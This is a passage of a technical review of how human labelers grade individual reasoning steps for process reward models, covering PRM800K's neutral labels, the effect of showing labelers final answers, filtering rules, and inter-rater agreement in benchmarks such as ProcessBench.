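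Xia and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the ambiguity of redundancy. Their test for redundant steps used PRM800K's own labels, so inconsistent labeling would lower the scores even of a model with good judgment. *PRO-Step* (2026) reports similar evidence from question answering with document search. It had Claude Opus 4.7 regrade steps that another model had labeled under the same criteria. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer but only 0.12 for reasoning steps, which were judged on whether they added new useful information. Only about a tenth of the 500 samples were reasoning steps, so the 0.12 is a rough estimate.

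Unclear labels may be only part of the explanation. In *Valid ≠ Necessary*, Lee and Yu (2026) took solutions to grade-school problems and inserted steps designed to be true but add nothing, including paraphrases, circular remarks and needlessly split calculations. They did this instead of asking people which steps were necessary, because good solutions to the same problem may need different steps. In a check of 120 inserted steps, most were unnecessary in the way they intended. Existing step evaluators often failed to tell the inserted steps from necessary reasoning, which isn't surprising because most process reward models learn mainly to detect errors.

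### How the first phase got stuck

In the first phase of PRM800K, labelers built solutions one step at a time. At each point they graded several candidate next steps from the model. The solution continued from a randomly selected positive candidate, or from a neutral one if none was positive. If every candidate was negative, labelers could write a step themselves.

Lightman and colleagues report that this often led to "endless sequences of neutral steps" that sounded reasonable but made very slow progress. A neutral step leaves the solution roughly where it was, so the model's next candidates are likely to resemble the last ones. Labelers preferred positive steps when the model offered any, but if every candidate was neutral, the solution gained another neutral step. Other solutions kept producing negative steps, which needed constant human correction.

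As a result, labelers spent a lot of time on long, uninteresting solutions, and many of the alternatives they graded were repetitive. The first phase produced only about 40,000 labels. For the second phase, OpenAI generated whole solutions in advance and ended each task at the first negative step. Idle steps could still lengthen a solution, but not indefinitely, because the solution was already complete when labeling began.

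The first phase shows why local validity is a weak guide for search. The neutral label recorded the problem accurately but did not, by itself, give the model better candidates.

### Whether neutral counts as good

The reward model gives each step three probabilities, *p*₊ for positive, *p*₀ for neutral and *p*₋ for negative. To rank solutions, Lightman and colleagues had to turn these into one score per step. Counting neutral as good gives *p*₊ + *p*₀, and counting it as bad gives *p*₊ alone. They tried both, combining the step scores by taking either their product or the lowest one:

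| | Product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as good | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as bad | 77.4% | 77.8% |

These figures are the shares of 500 test problems for which the selected solution had the right answer. Counting neutral steps as good gives four more right answers when solutions are ranked by the product of their step scores, and one fewer when they are ranked by their lowest step score.

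The choice can still change an individual solution's score greatly. Suppose a solution contains five idle steps, each with *p*₊ = 0.30 and *p*₀ = 0.68. These steps multiply the solution's score by 0.98⁵, or about 0.90, if neutral counts as good, but by 0.30⁵, or about 0.002, if it counts as bad. Accuracy probably changed so little because the test checks only final answers. Idle steps don't make an answer wrong, and a pool of up to 1,860 attempts will often include a correct solution with few of them.

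Whether neutral steps count as good matters more when the aim is to find errors. Xia and colleagues compared the same two scores on that task, and counting neutral as good was better for all seven of their models. For locating faulty steps, it raised AUC from 67.1% to 80.0% for the weakest model and from 89.6% to 92.8% for the strongest. This is to be expected, since a score that penalizes neutral steps will flag steps that contain no mistake.

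Xia and colleagues also used the neutral probability on its own to filter training data. They started with 10,000 model-written solutions and removed those in which any step had a neutral probability above 0.15, which left 71.9%. A model trained on the remainder solved 21.8% of MATH problems, compared with an average of 20.3% for random samples of the same size and 22.2% for the full set. Its solutions were also shorter than those of the models trained on random samples.

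For the rest of their paper, Lightman and colleagues counted neutral steps as good. This merges Great and Okay, so requiring a positive step to make progress doesn't affect the main results. It also largely settles the conflict with the wrong-direction clause, because a sensible failed attempt counts as good whether the labeler called it positive or neutral. Lambert writes that such labels reflect whether a step is correct and not necessarily whether the model is on the right path. This is nearly right for the merged scores, except that some clauses make a correct step Bad, including the one about obvious dead ends.

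Some later schemes record correctness and usefulness separately, so a developer doesn't have to guess why a step got a middle grade. For the benchmark in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025), people with master's degrees and PhDs marked each section of a solution for correctness and usefulness. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) has a grader rate each step's validity and local progress before combining the ratings into a positive, neutral or negative label. A positive label requires substantial progress but allows a minor validity issue, whereas OpenAI's labelers had to mark a mostly correct step Bad if it stated anything wrong.

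### Is reasonableness a hidden forecast?

It is possible to argue that expert reasonableness isn't a separate standard at all:

1. A plan is neither true nor false, so a labeler can't grade it for correctness.
2. A plan is reasonable only if it has a fair chance of working.
3. So a labeler who grades a plan for reasonableness is forecasting success.

If this is right, "reasonable" is only a politer word for "likely to succeed" wherever a solver proposes something instead of deducing it.

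The first premise is true of a bare proposal, and guidelines can separate proposals from deductions. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) labels a step "Propose" if it introduces a new angle or speculation, and "Deduce" if it carries out the previous idea or states its consequence. But many real plans come with reasons. In one of Lightman and colleagues' examples, a solver factoring *x*⁸ + 3*x*⁴ − 4 observes that the polynomial contains only even powers of *x* and proposes substituting *y* = *x*². The observation is true, and a labeler can confirm that the substitution is valid without predicting whether it will help. The same solver considers looking for rational roots, and the labeler can check that the relevant theorem applies to this polynomial.

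Several methods can pass these checks, and the truth of a step doesn't determine which method to use. Choosing among them can be most of the difficulty, as in another example, which asks the solver to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. Many trigonometric identities apply, and Lightman and colleagues note that most attempts fail because it is hard to tell which ones will help.

That problem also counts against the second premise, because it suggests that a plan can be reasonable even when the solver has almost no chance of completing it. The solver succeeded in only 0.1% of its attempts. Its successful solution starts with the observation that 100° is not a special angle, so identities will be needed. Any competent person would accept this step. If the chance of success after it is still about 0.1%, there is a more than 99% chance that all eight sampled continuations will fail and the step will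 get a hard label of "bad".

The premise is easier to defend if the relevant chance of working is a competent person's, not the model's. But "working" also has to mean something weaker than solving the problem. Listing the first few powers of 2 is reasonable because it may reveal a pattern, even if the solver has no idea yet how to finish. A high chance of success isn't enough to make a step reasonable, either. Anyone careful can solve the counting problem by testing all 100 numbers one by one, yet a labeler might reasonably call that a poor plan when three divisions would do. Whether a step is reasonable also depends on the effort it takes and on the alternatives.

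The second premise holds only in a weaker form: a plan isn't reasonable unless a competent person could see some chance that it would help. This is hard to deny, and it means that labelers who grade plans do look ahead. It doesn't mean that they estimate the probability of a right answer, or that a plan twice as likely to lead to one should get a higher grade.

Sampling tries a plan out many times, so it can reveal facts that nobody could have seen when choosing the plan. This separates a step's likelihood of success from its reasonableness. A common reply is that a forecast from what was known at the time differs from knowing how things ended. That difference doesn't separate the two by itself, because sampled labels don't use the solver's actual ending either.

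Suppose two substitutions look equally promising, but one simplifies the equation and the other produces ten lines of algebra and no solution. Eight continuations from each might give soft labels of 0.75 and 0. A labeler who judges each step by what was known when it was taken should give both the same grade. The reply therefore works once it specifies that the forecast is made by someone who hasn't yet tried the plan. This also fits Lightman's account in the talk that labelers didn't necessarily worry about the final answer and considered whether the reasoning made sense up to each step.

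Labelers can follow this standard only if they ignore what they know from outside the step. OpenAI gave them the final answers and mostly showed them solutions with wrong final answers, so they often had reason to suspect that a plan would fail. The words "immediately obvious" provide some protection, because a labeler can mark a step Bad only if the failure is visible at that step.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, adapted OpenAI's criteria for a model grader but left out the requirement that a dead end be obvious. To label steps in subjects such as law and biology, they had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct find the first bad step in each solution. Their prompt still accepts a logical approach that ultimately goes in the wrong direction, but it also counts a step as bad if it "leads to dead ends". A sensible approach that fails ten lines later fits both descriptions, so the prompt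 supports either label.

The conflict matters because Zeng and colleagues gave every step before the first bad one the same label, whether the grader rated it good or okay, so the data depends only on which steps are rated bad. The grader also sees the whole solution and the correct answer, and the prompt lists contradicting that answer as a form of incorrectness. The grader can therefore mark down a plan because the plan later failed, which OpenAI's original wording told people not to do.

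## What labelers are told about the answer

In the best-known labeling projects, including OpenAI's, labelers could usually see the final answer. Seeing it can affect how they grade the steps, however the guideline is worded.

### What the labelers saw

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the newest of the five datasets compared here, has expert grades for 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral-exam level.

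| Dataset | Final answer | Reference solution | Other help or instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Find the first major mistake |
| PRM800K | Yes | No | Check each step within about 30 seconds |
| ProcessBench | Yes | Yes | Verify every step anyway |
| Hard2Verify | If the problem has one | Yes | Other approaches may be valid; internet, software and language models allowed as aids |
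| AdvancedMathBench | If the official solution has one | Sometimes | Model-written assessments and guesses at the first error, not to be trusted by default |

Only the PRM800K labelers got the answer without the working. Lightman and colleagues withheld the working so that labelers wouldn't favor one route to the answer, and supplied the answer because it sometimes helps labelers clear up misunderstandings. For instance, a labeler who reads "divisible by 2 or by 3" as "divisible by exactly one of them" will expect 51 and may reject a correct subtraction. Seeing that the answer is 67 would prompt the labeler to reread the question.

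Uesato and colleagues saw signs of the bias toward one route. At first they asked labelers to find and rewrite each mistaken step, and some rewrites stayed too close to the reference solution even though the model was following a different valid approach. In the counting problem, a model could count the 33 numbers divisible by neither 2 nor 3 and subtract them from 100. If it miscounted, a labeler with the usual solution might replace the faulty line with "there are 50 multiples of 2", which doesn't fit the model's approach. This observation is informal and concerns rewriting, so it only hints that labelers also graded unfamiliar approaches too harshly. *GRACE* (2023), a study of guiding a model's reasoning step by step, later used the same definition of a major mistake and also gave labelers the reference solution.

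Pandit and colleagues warned their labelers that the official solution was only one example of a valid approach, but a warning may not be enough. Kong and colleagues use a model to compare other models' verdicts with experts' written comments, and they instruct it to ignore scores, marking schemes and reference solutions cited only for scoring. Some comments presumably contained these things, so some experts probably graded partly against the official proof.

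The model-written assessments in AdvancedMathBench could also lead experts to overlook errors that the assessments missed. Because the labels are used to test models, a model that misses the same errors would then look more accurate than it is. *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025) avoided this problem by hiding its model graders' predictions from the three graduate students who labeled the steps. Kong and colleagues relied on telling experts to use their own judgment. The experts evidently didn't defer to models in general, because they rejected 251 proofs that Intern-S2-Preview-35B, the model that screened proofs for labeling, accepted in a later test.

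### Why labelers get this help

Labelers may need to be given the answer when problems are difficult. ProcessBench's labelers had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had passed an exam, and they only had to find errors, not solve the problems. Zheng and colleagues report that the labelers still hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, which slowed their work and lowered its quality. Zheng and colleagues then gave them the answers and reference solutions.

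Labelers can often use a reference solution and still judge a step's local validity. If the reference solution confirms that there are 33 multiples of 3, a labeler who therefore rejects "there are 34" is judging whether the step is true. The final answer rarely confirms an earlier step like this. It can correct a labeler's misreading of the problem, but otherwise it mainly shows whether the solution succeeded. OpenAI gave labelers the final answer without the working, which reduced the bias toward one method but left them with the information most closely tied to the outcome.

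### What a wrong answer implies about each step

Suppose a solution has eight steps, each with an independent 3% chance of being wrong, and the answer is wrong exactly when at least one step is. The chance of a wrong answer is

1 − 0.97⁸ ≈ 0.216.

A labeler who learns that the answer is wrong should therefore raise the suspicion on each step from 3% to

0.03 / 0.216 ≈ 0.14,

or 14%, before reading any of them. The suspicion keeps growing as the labeler accepts steps, because the error must be in one of those that remain. If the labeler has been right to accept the earlier steps, the chance that the next one is wrong is:

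| Steps already accepted | Answer unknown | Answer known to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 14% |
| 4 | 3% | 26% |
| 6 | 3% | 51% |
| 7 | 3% | 100% |

This matters most when a step is hard to judge. Suppose a step has a gap in its argument, and such gaps are four times as common in wrong steps as in sound ones. A labeler who doesn't know whether the final answer is right should think the step 11% likely to be wrong. If the labeler knows the final answer is wrong, that probability rises to 39% for the first step and 80% for a step that follows six accepted ones. A labeler who rejects any step that is probably wrong would reject this one only in the last case, although the gap is the same in all three.

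The reasoning is sound and will often help the labeler find a real error. But the label then depends on how the solution turned out, regardless of what the guideline tells labelers to consider. A labeler following OpenAI's instructions could see a dead end as "immediately obvious" because they already know from the answer that something went wrong.

Learning that the answer is right, by contrast, lowers the probability that any given step is wrong. If one faulty solution in five still reaches the right answer, that probability falls from 3% to 0.7%. Labelers might then read less carefully. The labelers Uesato and colleagues used to measure trace error had the reference solutions, so they may have missed some wrong steps for this reason.

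When the reward model scores a step, it has none of the information labelers were given about the answer. If labelers reject a doubtful step when the solution fails and accept it when the solution succeeds, the reward model can fit their labels only by estimating how often such steps lead to failure, so it would learn to predict success even if the guideline never mentioned success.

The models tested as graders on Hard2Verify and AdvancedMathBench don't see the official solutions that the labelers used, so some of their disagreement with the human labels may come from having less information, not from worse judgment. Pandit and colleagues want these models to work without the answer, and they favored open-ended problems partly so that a model that had seen the answer in training couldn't "cheat".

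### Choosing solutions that probably contain an error

PRM800K's labelers could also learn what to expect from the mix of solutions they received. In each of the second phase's ten rounds, OpenAI generated several solutions to each problem, ranked them with its current reward model, and sent labelers the highest-scoring ones that had wrong answers. It retrained the reward model between rounds. In the first phase, when labelers built solutions from steps they had approved, 85.1% of solutions reached the correct answer. In the second phase, 13.2% did, and most of those were solutions that researchers had added on purpose or that the automatic answer checker had misgraded.

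A labeler who noticed this pattern could expect an error before reading the solution or comparing its answer with the correct one. In the eight-step example, an 86.8% chance of a wrong answer raises the labeler's suspicion of each step to 12%, almost as high as it would be if they knew the answer was wrong.

Lightman and colleagues chose these solutions because the reward model had to be wrong about at least one step in each, so the labels would be especially informative. They tested a similar strategy by using their large reward model to label steps for smaller ones. When 80% of the solutions were convincing ones with wrong answers, training was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as with solutions chosen at random. The experiment didn't measure how this selection might affect human labelers, who, unlike a fixed reward model, can come to expect errors.

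Other projects gave labelers less reason to expect an error. Uesato and colleagues chose problems for which the model's most common answer was wrong and had labelers grade three solutions to each. This favored hard problems, but the solutions still had a mix of right and wrong answers. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues sampled equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers.

A surplus of faulty solutions can also affect the model trained on the labels, even if every label is accurate. Kong and colleagues chose proofs that a model grader judged inconsistently across repeated runs, and many of these contained errors. Training their own grader on more expert labels for such proofs raised the share of faulty proofs it caught from 72.1% to 79.8%, but lowered the share of valid proofs it accepted from 66.1% to 56.8%. To restore the balance, they had models repair faulty proofs using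 the experts' suggestions, then added about 1,200 repaired proofs that passed a check by stronger models to the training data. The grader then accepted 81.4% of valid proofs and caught 77.0% of faulty ones. The test used only 94 proofs, so the sizes of these changes are rough.

PRM800K is probably less exposed to this problem. Labelers marked 74.1% of second-phase steps correct, because failed solutions usually contain several sound steps before the first error. The reward model's training data therefore included many correct steps, though few solutions that were correct throughout.

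### Discarding labels that conflict with the answer

ProcessBench's 3,400 solutions divide as follows:

| | Labelers found an error | Labelers found no error |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answer | 521 | 1,179 |
| Wrong final answer | 1,700 | 0 |

Labelers who knew the right answer still found an error in nearly a third of the 521 solutions in the top row, all of which had reached that answer. This is good evidence that labelers who know the answer don't simply judge the steps by whether the final answer is right.

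The zero isn't evidence of the same independence for wrong answers, because Zheng and colleagues discarded every wrong-answer solution in which labelers found no error. They report that this happened in under 1% of cases, mostly on olympiad-level problems. The format of PRM800K has a similar effect. Its labeling tasks end when the labeler finds an error or the solution reaches the correct answer, unless the problem is broken or the labeler gives up.

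In *LSR-BEN*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the same filter to solutions in science and logic. Their benchmark contains 3,595 solutions. Three labelers graded each one, and those who disagreed saw one another's labels and reasons, then had up to two rounds to reply or change their minds. Sun and colleagues discarded about 15% of the solutions, including those on which labelers never reached a majority. They don't report whether labelers saw the correct answers, but either way, the filter keeps approvals of failed solutions out of the data.

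There is a good argument for this filter in mathematics. If every step of a solution is correct, including the last, the answer is correct too. So if the answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and labelers who found no wrong step must have missed it. Uesato and colleagues likewise call a fully correct solution with a wrong answer impossible "by construction". On this view, the filter removes known labeling mistakes while discarding very little data.

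The argument holds as long as the answer is wrong. Zheng and colleagues used a language model to compare answers with the reference, and this kind of check can make mistakes, as OpenAI's automatic checker sometimes did. The reference answer could also be wrong. In either case, the labelers may have been right to find no error, and discarding the solution removes evidence of the mistake in the check or the reference.

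Even when the filter removes only mistakes, nobody can use the published labels to study when labelers approve a solution that fails. The rate of under 1% doesn't resolve that question, because the labelers had the answers. A labeler who accepted every earlier step could still reject "the total is 83" by comparing it with the correct answer, 67. Publishing the discarded solutions separately would preserve this evidence without adding likely mistakes to the benchmark.

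The filter also doesn't check whether labelers found the right error, and knowing that some step is wrong doesn't justify rejecting any particular one. Suppose a solver tries a sensible substitution and makes an arithmetic slip five lines later. If a labeler marks the substitution as wrong, the label passes the filter, but it doesn't pass if the labeler finds no error.

Outside mathematics, a wrong answer doesn't always mean that a step was wrong. LSR-Ben includes inductive problems, in which a solver infers a rule from examples. Given 1, 2, 4, a solver might infer that each number doubles and predict 8, when the expected answer is 7 because the differences grow by one. The doubling rule fits every example, so a labeler could reasonably find no fault with the reasoning, but the filter would discard that judgment.

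LSR-Ben's definition of a logical error doesn't resolve such cases. Sun and colleagues count a conclusion as a logical error if it can't be "logically derived or inferred" from the available information. If that means strict deduction, no prediction from examples qualifies, yet labelers found no error in 198 of the 400 inductive solutions. If it allows reasonable inference, both 7 and 8 may qualify, and only the expected answer distinguishes them. The inductive problems come from a synthetic dataset with explicit rules, so their examples may allow fewer alternative answers than this one does. The problem also arises outside induction, such as when an agent searches the right menu for a phone setting that isn't there. If a filter required a bad step whenever the task failed, someone would have to blame the search.

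### Labeling without the answer

*Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) had three people label 100 steps as biased or unbiased, and showed them only the question and the reasoning. Labeling without the answer is easier here than for an olympiad problem, since labelers can often recognize a stereotype without working out the correct answer. The study didn't compare these labels with ones from people who had the answers.

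ProcessBench comes closer to a comparison, because its labelers had difficulty before they received any help. But Zheng and colleagues give no figures for the change in speed or quality. They also supplied the answers and reference solutions together, so their account doesn't show the effect of each. It also doesn't show whether labelers began to reject different kinds of steps or simply became more accurate.

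How much labelers can learn from the outcome also depends on the problem. In Hard2Verify, 78.5% of the solutions are to open-ended problems, so labelers often can't identify a failed solution by comparing two numbers. They can check a claim against the official proof, but they still have to read the model's proof to find out whether it works. Lightman and colleagues expect easily checked answers to be less common in more complex domains, where labelers would have to rely on reading the solution more often.

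For problems with a known answer, a developer could measure how seeing it affects labelers' judgments. Labelers would grade each solution without the answer, then revise their labels after seeing it, and the developer would keep both versions. If the revisions mostly corrected labels on false statements that labelers had missed, the answer would be helping them check the steps. If labelers mostly downgraded true statements and sensible plans, they would be grading the outcome.

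## Where labelers disagree, and what the disagreement shows

When two labelers give the same step different grades, one may have missed something, or they may be applying different standards. Uesato and colleagues had two people label some of their solutions. Labelers agreed on the position of the first wrong step 92% of the time in solutions collected to train the process reward model, with a Cohen's kappa of .915. On solutions with the right final answer, they agreed 87% of the time on whether the whole solution was correct, but kappa was only .34.

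### How 87% agreement can give a kappa of .34

Write *A* for the share of solutions on which two labelers agree and *C* for the share on which they would agree by chance. Then

kappa = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*).

If *A* is 0.87 and kappa is .34, *C* must be about 0.80. Chance agreement is this high only when labelers give most solutions the same label. If each labeler marks a share *f* of the solutions faulty, then

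*C* = *f*² + (1 − *f*)²,

which comes to 0.80 when *f* is about 0.11. Each labeler therefore marked roughly one solution in nine as faulty. Out of 100 solutions, the labels would divide like this:

| | Second labeler: faulty | Second labeler: correct |
|---|---|---|
| First labeler: faulty | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| First labeler: correct | 6.5 | 82.4 |

Most of the 87% agreement comes from solutions that both labelers accepted. When one labeler marked a solution faulty, the other agreed only about 41% of the time.

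Kappa depends heavily on how common faulty solutions are. If half of the solutions had been faulty, the same 87% agreement would have given a kappa of .74. The kappa of .34 therefore doesn't prove that the labelers were careless, but it does matter for trace error, which counts only the solutions marked faulty. Averaged over the ten systems that Uesato and colleagues tested, both labelers found an error in 2.4% of right-answer solutions, and at least one did in 13.6%. For the system with the lowest trace error, 3.4%, at least one labeler found an error in 6.8% of these solutions, but both labelers never marked the same solution faulty.

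Uesato and colleagues attribute the lower agreement on right-answer solutions to subtler errors. Wrong-answer solutions often contain one fairly clear mistake, but it can be hard to tell whether a step in a right-answer solution is wrong at all. They print five randomly chosen right-answer solutions that labelers had marked faulty. Some contain obvious nonsense, such as "1 boy for every 10 boys". But in one, the labeler objected to a blank line before the final answer, and Uesato and colleagues write that they would have called the solution correct. In another, the labeler rejected a line that calculates the price of 60 cookies at $0.1000000000000002 each as $6.

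In disputes like these, labelers disagree about how serious a fault has to be, which the phrase "major mistake" doesn't specify. A labeler who cared only about reaching the right answer would pass both lines, and so would one who checked for truth but ignored trivial slips. Readers can't tell from the label alone which kind of labeler graded the step.

The explanation is plausible, but comparing .915 with .34 doesn't test it well. In one task labelers choose a position among several steps, while in the other they answer a yes-or-no question about the whole solution. Chance agreement on the position was at most about 12%, so kappa stays close to the raw figure. Many of the training solutions also had wrong answers, and labelers knew that these contained a mistake.

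The 92% agreement figure is also somewhat too high, because Uesato and colleagues removed four of their 21 labelers for agreeing with others less than 75% of the time, then measured agreement on the same solutions. They expect the effect to be small, since most labelers agreed with their colleagues either very often or rarely. A better test would have the same labelers answer the same question about solutions with right and wrong answers.

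### Agreeing that there is an error, but not where

ProcessBench provides more detail, because Zheng and colleagues gave every solution to at least three labelers. If the first three didn't give the same answer, more labelers graded the solution until three agreed. If no three of five agreed, Zheng and colleagues discarded it. The table shows how often the first three labelers were unanimous, and how often a faulty solution needed all five:

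| Source of problems | Correct solutions: first three agree | Faulty solutions: first three agree | Faulty solutions: all five needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 95.9% | 66.7% | 12.1% |
| MATH (competition) | 91.9% | 59.4% | 16.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 85.0% | 52.8% | 23.1% |
| Omni-MATH | 80.1% | 47.8% | 26.6% |

These percentages cover only the solutions that Zheng and colleagues kept after discarding about 30%. Across the whole benchmark, the first three labelers were unanimous on about 66% of the kept solutions. If nearly all the discards were due to disagreement, they were unanimous on about 46% of all the solutions graded. The labelers were experts with reference solutions, so less prepared labelers would probably agree less often.

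The way ProcessBench selects correct solutions may explain why this seems to reverse the earlier result, in which labelers agreed better on where an error was than on whether a solution was correct. A ProcessBench solution counts as correct only after three labelers have judged it correct. Solutions with right answers that divided the labelers could be labeled faulty or discarded, which would leave the easier cases in the correct group.

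Faulty solutions also give labelers more ways to disagree. Labelers can mark a solution as error-free in only one way, but they can place the first error in an eight-step solution at any of eight steps. Suppose a solver working on the counting problem tries a third of 100, writes "so there are 33.3 such numbers", drops the idea, and later concludes that the total is 83. A labeler who treats the 33.3 as a claim will mark that line, while one who treats it as part of a sensible experiment will mark the 83. Both agree that the solution is faulty, but ProcessBench counts this as a disagreement because they marked different steps.

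Suppose two of five labelers mark the 33.3, two mark the 83, and the last misses both. Zheng and colleagues' rule would discard the solution, although four labelers found it faulty. The rule protects the benchmark from unreliable labels, but it probably also removes solutions in which the first error depends on the labeler's standard, and those would be the most useful for comparing standards.

Labelers agree less on harder problems, for at least two possible reasons. They may make more mistakes when the mathematics is difficult. Olympiad solutions also leave more for the reader to fill in, so labelers have to decide more often whether a step is sufficiently justified. Counts of unanimous labels can't separate the two reasons.

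### What screening labelers can establish

Before people could label the main part of PRM800K, OpenAI had them grade 30 test questions. Researchers had marked which steps in each were reasonable to label as incorrect, and candidates had to match them at least 75% of the time, so they could disagree on seven questions and still pass. In each later round, OpenAI mixed in 10 to 20 more test problems, removed labelers whose work quality fell too far, and used the results to prepare teaching material on common mistakes.

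Uesato and colleagues used a much shorter test, with four solutions on which three of the authors had agreed about the first major mistake. Candidates had to label at least three correctly, and 21 of 91 did. Someone who finds the agreed mistake only half the time would still pass 31% of the time, which may be why four of the 21 later had to be removed.

Screening of this kind can catch people who lack the mathematics or don't read carefully. Uesato and colleagues looked at the disagreements involving the four removed labelers and found that these labelers had typically made errors. Much of the disagreement in that project therefore came from poor work, and removing that work presumably improved the labels.

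But high agreement among the remaining labelers doesn't show what standard they apply. Suppose one labeler grades by local validity and another by success likelihood. On most steps, the two standards lead to the same label. Suppose they can conflict on one step in ten, such as "there are 34 multiples of 3 and 17 of 6", and the labelers disagree on half of those steps. They will then agree on 95% of all steps. If each marks 26% of steps as wrong, roughly the share in PRM800K's second phase, kappa is .87.

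These two labelers are answering different questions, even though their kappa of .87 would please most project teams. The kappa is high because ordinary steps outnumber awkward ones.

Choosing test questions on which the researchers all agree makes this problem worse, because those questions are likely to contain errors that are clear under any standard. Including borderline steps would help, but only to the extent that the researchers label them correctly. If the researchers mark a sensible plan wrong because they know it failed, candidates who judge plans by their results will pass, and candidates who follow a written instruction to accept sensible plans will lose points. The labelers who pass would then agree with one another and with the researchers, but not with the guideline.

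A better check would report agreement separately for each kind of awkward step, including canceling errors, repaired mistakes, idle remarks and sensible plans that fail. It would also report how each labeler rated the disputed steps, to distinguish different standards from noise caused by labelers occasionally missing errors. For example, if one labeler consistently accepts canceling errors and another consistently rejects them, they are using different standards.

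### Asking about validity and usefulness separately

A single grade for each step makes it hard to see what labelers disagree about. They might tend to agree on whether a step is valid but differ over whether it is useful. Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) argue for something close to this in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*. They treat reasoning correctness as an objective criterion because logical correctness is well defined, and they avoid tasks that need subjective judgments of relevance. Their example of a subjective judgment is whether a summary includes the important content of its source, which applies only loosely to steps in a solution.

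Results are less clear-cut in studies that ask separate questions about each step. In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, labelers checked each step of answers to general-knowledge questions, recording whether it was relevant, whether a source supported its facts, and whether it followed logically from earlier steps. Each question and answer got five sets of labels. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works with any number of labelers, was .49 for support from a source and .46 for logic.

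The low logic score is surprising because the instructions removed one obvious source of disagreement. Labelers had to assume that all outside facts were true. If an answer says that Texas has 39.53 million people and California 39.24 million, the conclusion that Texas has more is logically correct, even though the figure for Texas is wrong. One labeler could also judge the logic and another the facts, since attending to both at once can interfere with judgment. Labelers still often disagreed about whether one statement followed from another. Answers to everyday questions leave many premises unstated, and labelers probably differed over which ones they could supply themselves.

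A criterion can be well defined and still be hard to apply consistently. The .46 figure doesn't carry over directly to mathematics, where the premises are usually more explicit, but it is evidence that assessing local validity requires judgment.

*General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) compared the two kinds of judgment on arithmetic problems, common-knowledge questions and puzzles about flipping coins. Eight people judged steps for relevance (whether the step was "helpful in reaching the final solution"), mathematical accuracy, consistency with earlier steps and overall correctness. Agreement varied widely, even though the researchers had clarified the guidelines after a pilot study. They suspect this is because people reason in different styles. Missing categories can't explain much of the variation, because under 2% of the errors people marked fell outside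 relevance, accuracy and consistency.

The coin puzzles show why usefulness can be hard to judge. In one of these puzzles, one person might flip a coin and another leave it alone, and the solver has to work out which side is up. A model grader in the same study gave lower relevance scores to steps in which nobody flipped the coin. Those steps don't change which side is up, but the solution would have a gap without them. Similarly, a person grading "100 is even" has to work out whether anything later depends on it.

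### Defects that labelers can see

More recent evidence comes from agents that write and repair software. He, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ProcCtrlBench*, had two experienced people review each of 200 agent runs for 11 kinds of defect, with a third person to settle disagreements. Kappa before those decisions was .65 overall, but it varied considerably between defects:

| Defect | What the labeler looks for | Kappa |
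|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Step | Nearly the same action again, with no meaningful change in between | .77 |
| Long Chain | A run that keeps growing without consolidating its progress | .75 |
| Dead Step | An action whose result affects nothing later | .72 |
| Context Coupling | Parts of the system share so much information that their boundaries blur | .55 |
| Wrapper Workflow | A layer that passes work along without adding anything | .52 |
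| Weak Tool | A suitable tool that the agent has trouble finding or using reliably | .47 |

He and colleagues attribute the pattern to how visible each defect is. A labeler can point to a repeated command in the record of the run, but to identify a weak tool, the labeler has to judge what the agent should have used and why it didn't. The difference in kappa doesn't seem to come from how common the defects are, because the figures for Duplicate Step and Weak Tool both imply chance agreement of about 50%.

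These defects all make a run wasteful or badly organized, and none is a false statement, so the results bear on usefulness much more than on validity. Labelers evidently can agree about usefulness when the guideline ties it to something they can observe, such as whether an action's result affects anything later. That question is much narrower than whether the action contributes to the goal.

The guideline also listed exceptions. For example, running the same test twice isn't a duplicate step if the agent edited the code in between. Labelers had to judge whether a pattern was a real defect in the context of the task, and not mark a step just because it repeated something or failed. This makes the questions harder to answer mechanically, but it brings the labels closer to what the developer wants to know.

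Labelers agree more on whether an action is a dead step partly because they have to read the rest of the run to decide, so they know what happened next. A labeler judging expert reasonableness should ignore that information. A sensible search that happens to find nothing useful could look dead in hindsight, even though a competent person would have tried it. Higher agreement would therefore be a poor reason to choose the dead-step question for grading a solution step by step if the aim is to reward sensible attempts.

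### Disputed labels that never reach the dataset

Published agreement figures can also leave out the hardest cases. Zhao and colleagues report that two members of their research team agreed over 95% of the time on which steps were wrong in reasoning about sound recordings. The two reviewed a sample of 200 solutions, all from a group that two model graders had already labeled identically. The result is good evidence that the labels in this group are reliable, but weak evidence of how often people would agree on the solutions where the models differed.

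The same two reviewers agreed on the type of error over 85% of the time, less often than they agreed on its position. Labelers can therefore reject the same step for different reasons. For example, one may object to a false observation and the other to a bad inference from it. In a dataset with only good and bad labels, this counts as full agreement.

Some projects resolve disagreements before they publish. In *ProJudge*, Ai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had six experts grade solutions to science and mathematics problems, and had a random subset graded more than once. Solutions with large discrepancies went back for relabeling. The experts met regularly to discuss difficult cases, and the team kept updating the written guideline. This probably made the labels more consistent, but because the guideline changed, experts may have graded early and late solutions under slightly different rules.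 Readers who see only the final labels can't tell which judgments were clear from the start and which followed from a decision at a meeting.

Later users of a dataset can remove disagreements too. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* adds separate scores for mathematical accuracy, consistency and overall correctness to the steps in PRM800K. It then drops steps that people had marked bad but that scored well on all three. Some of these labels were surely mistakes. But under OpenAI's instructions, a true step can also be bad because it takes too long to verify or heads into an obvious dead end. A labeler who rejected such a step followed the guideline, but the filter would discard the label as noise. This makes the data more consistent by moving it closer to local validity.

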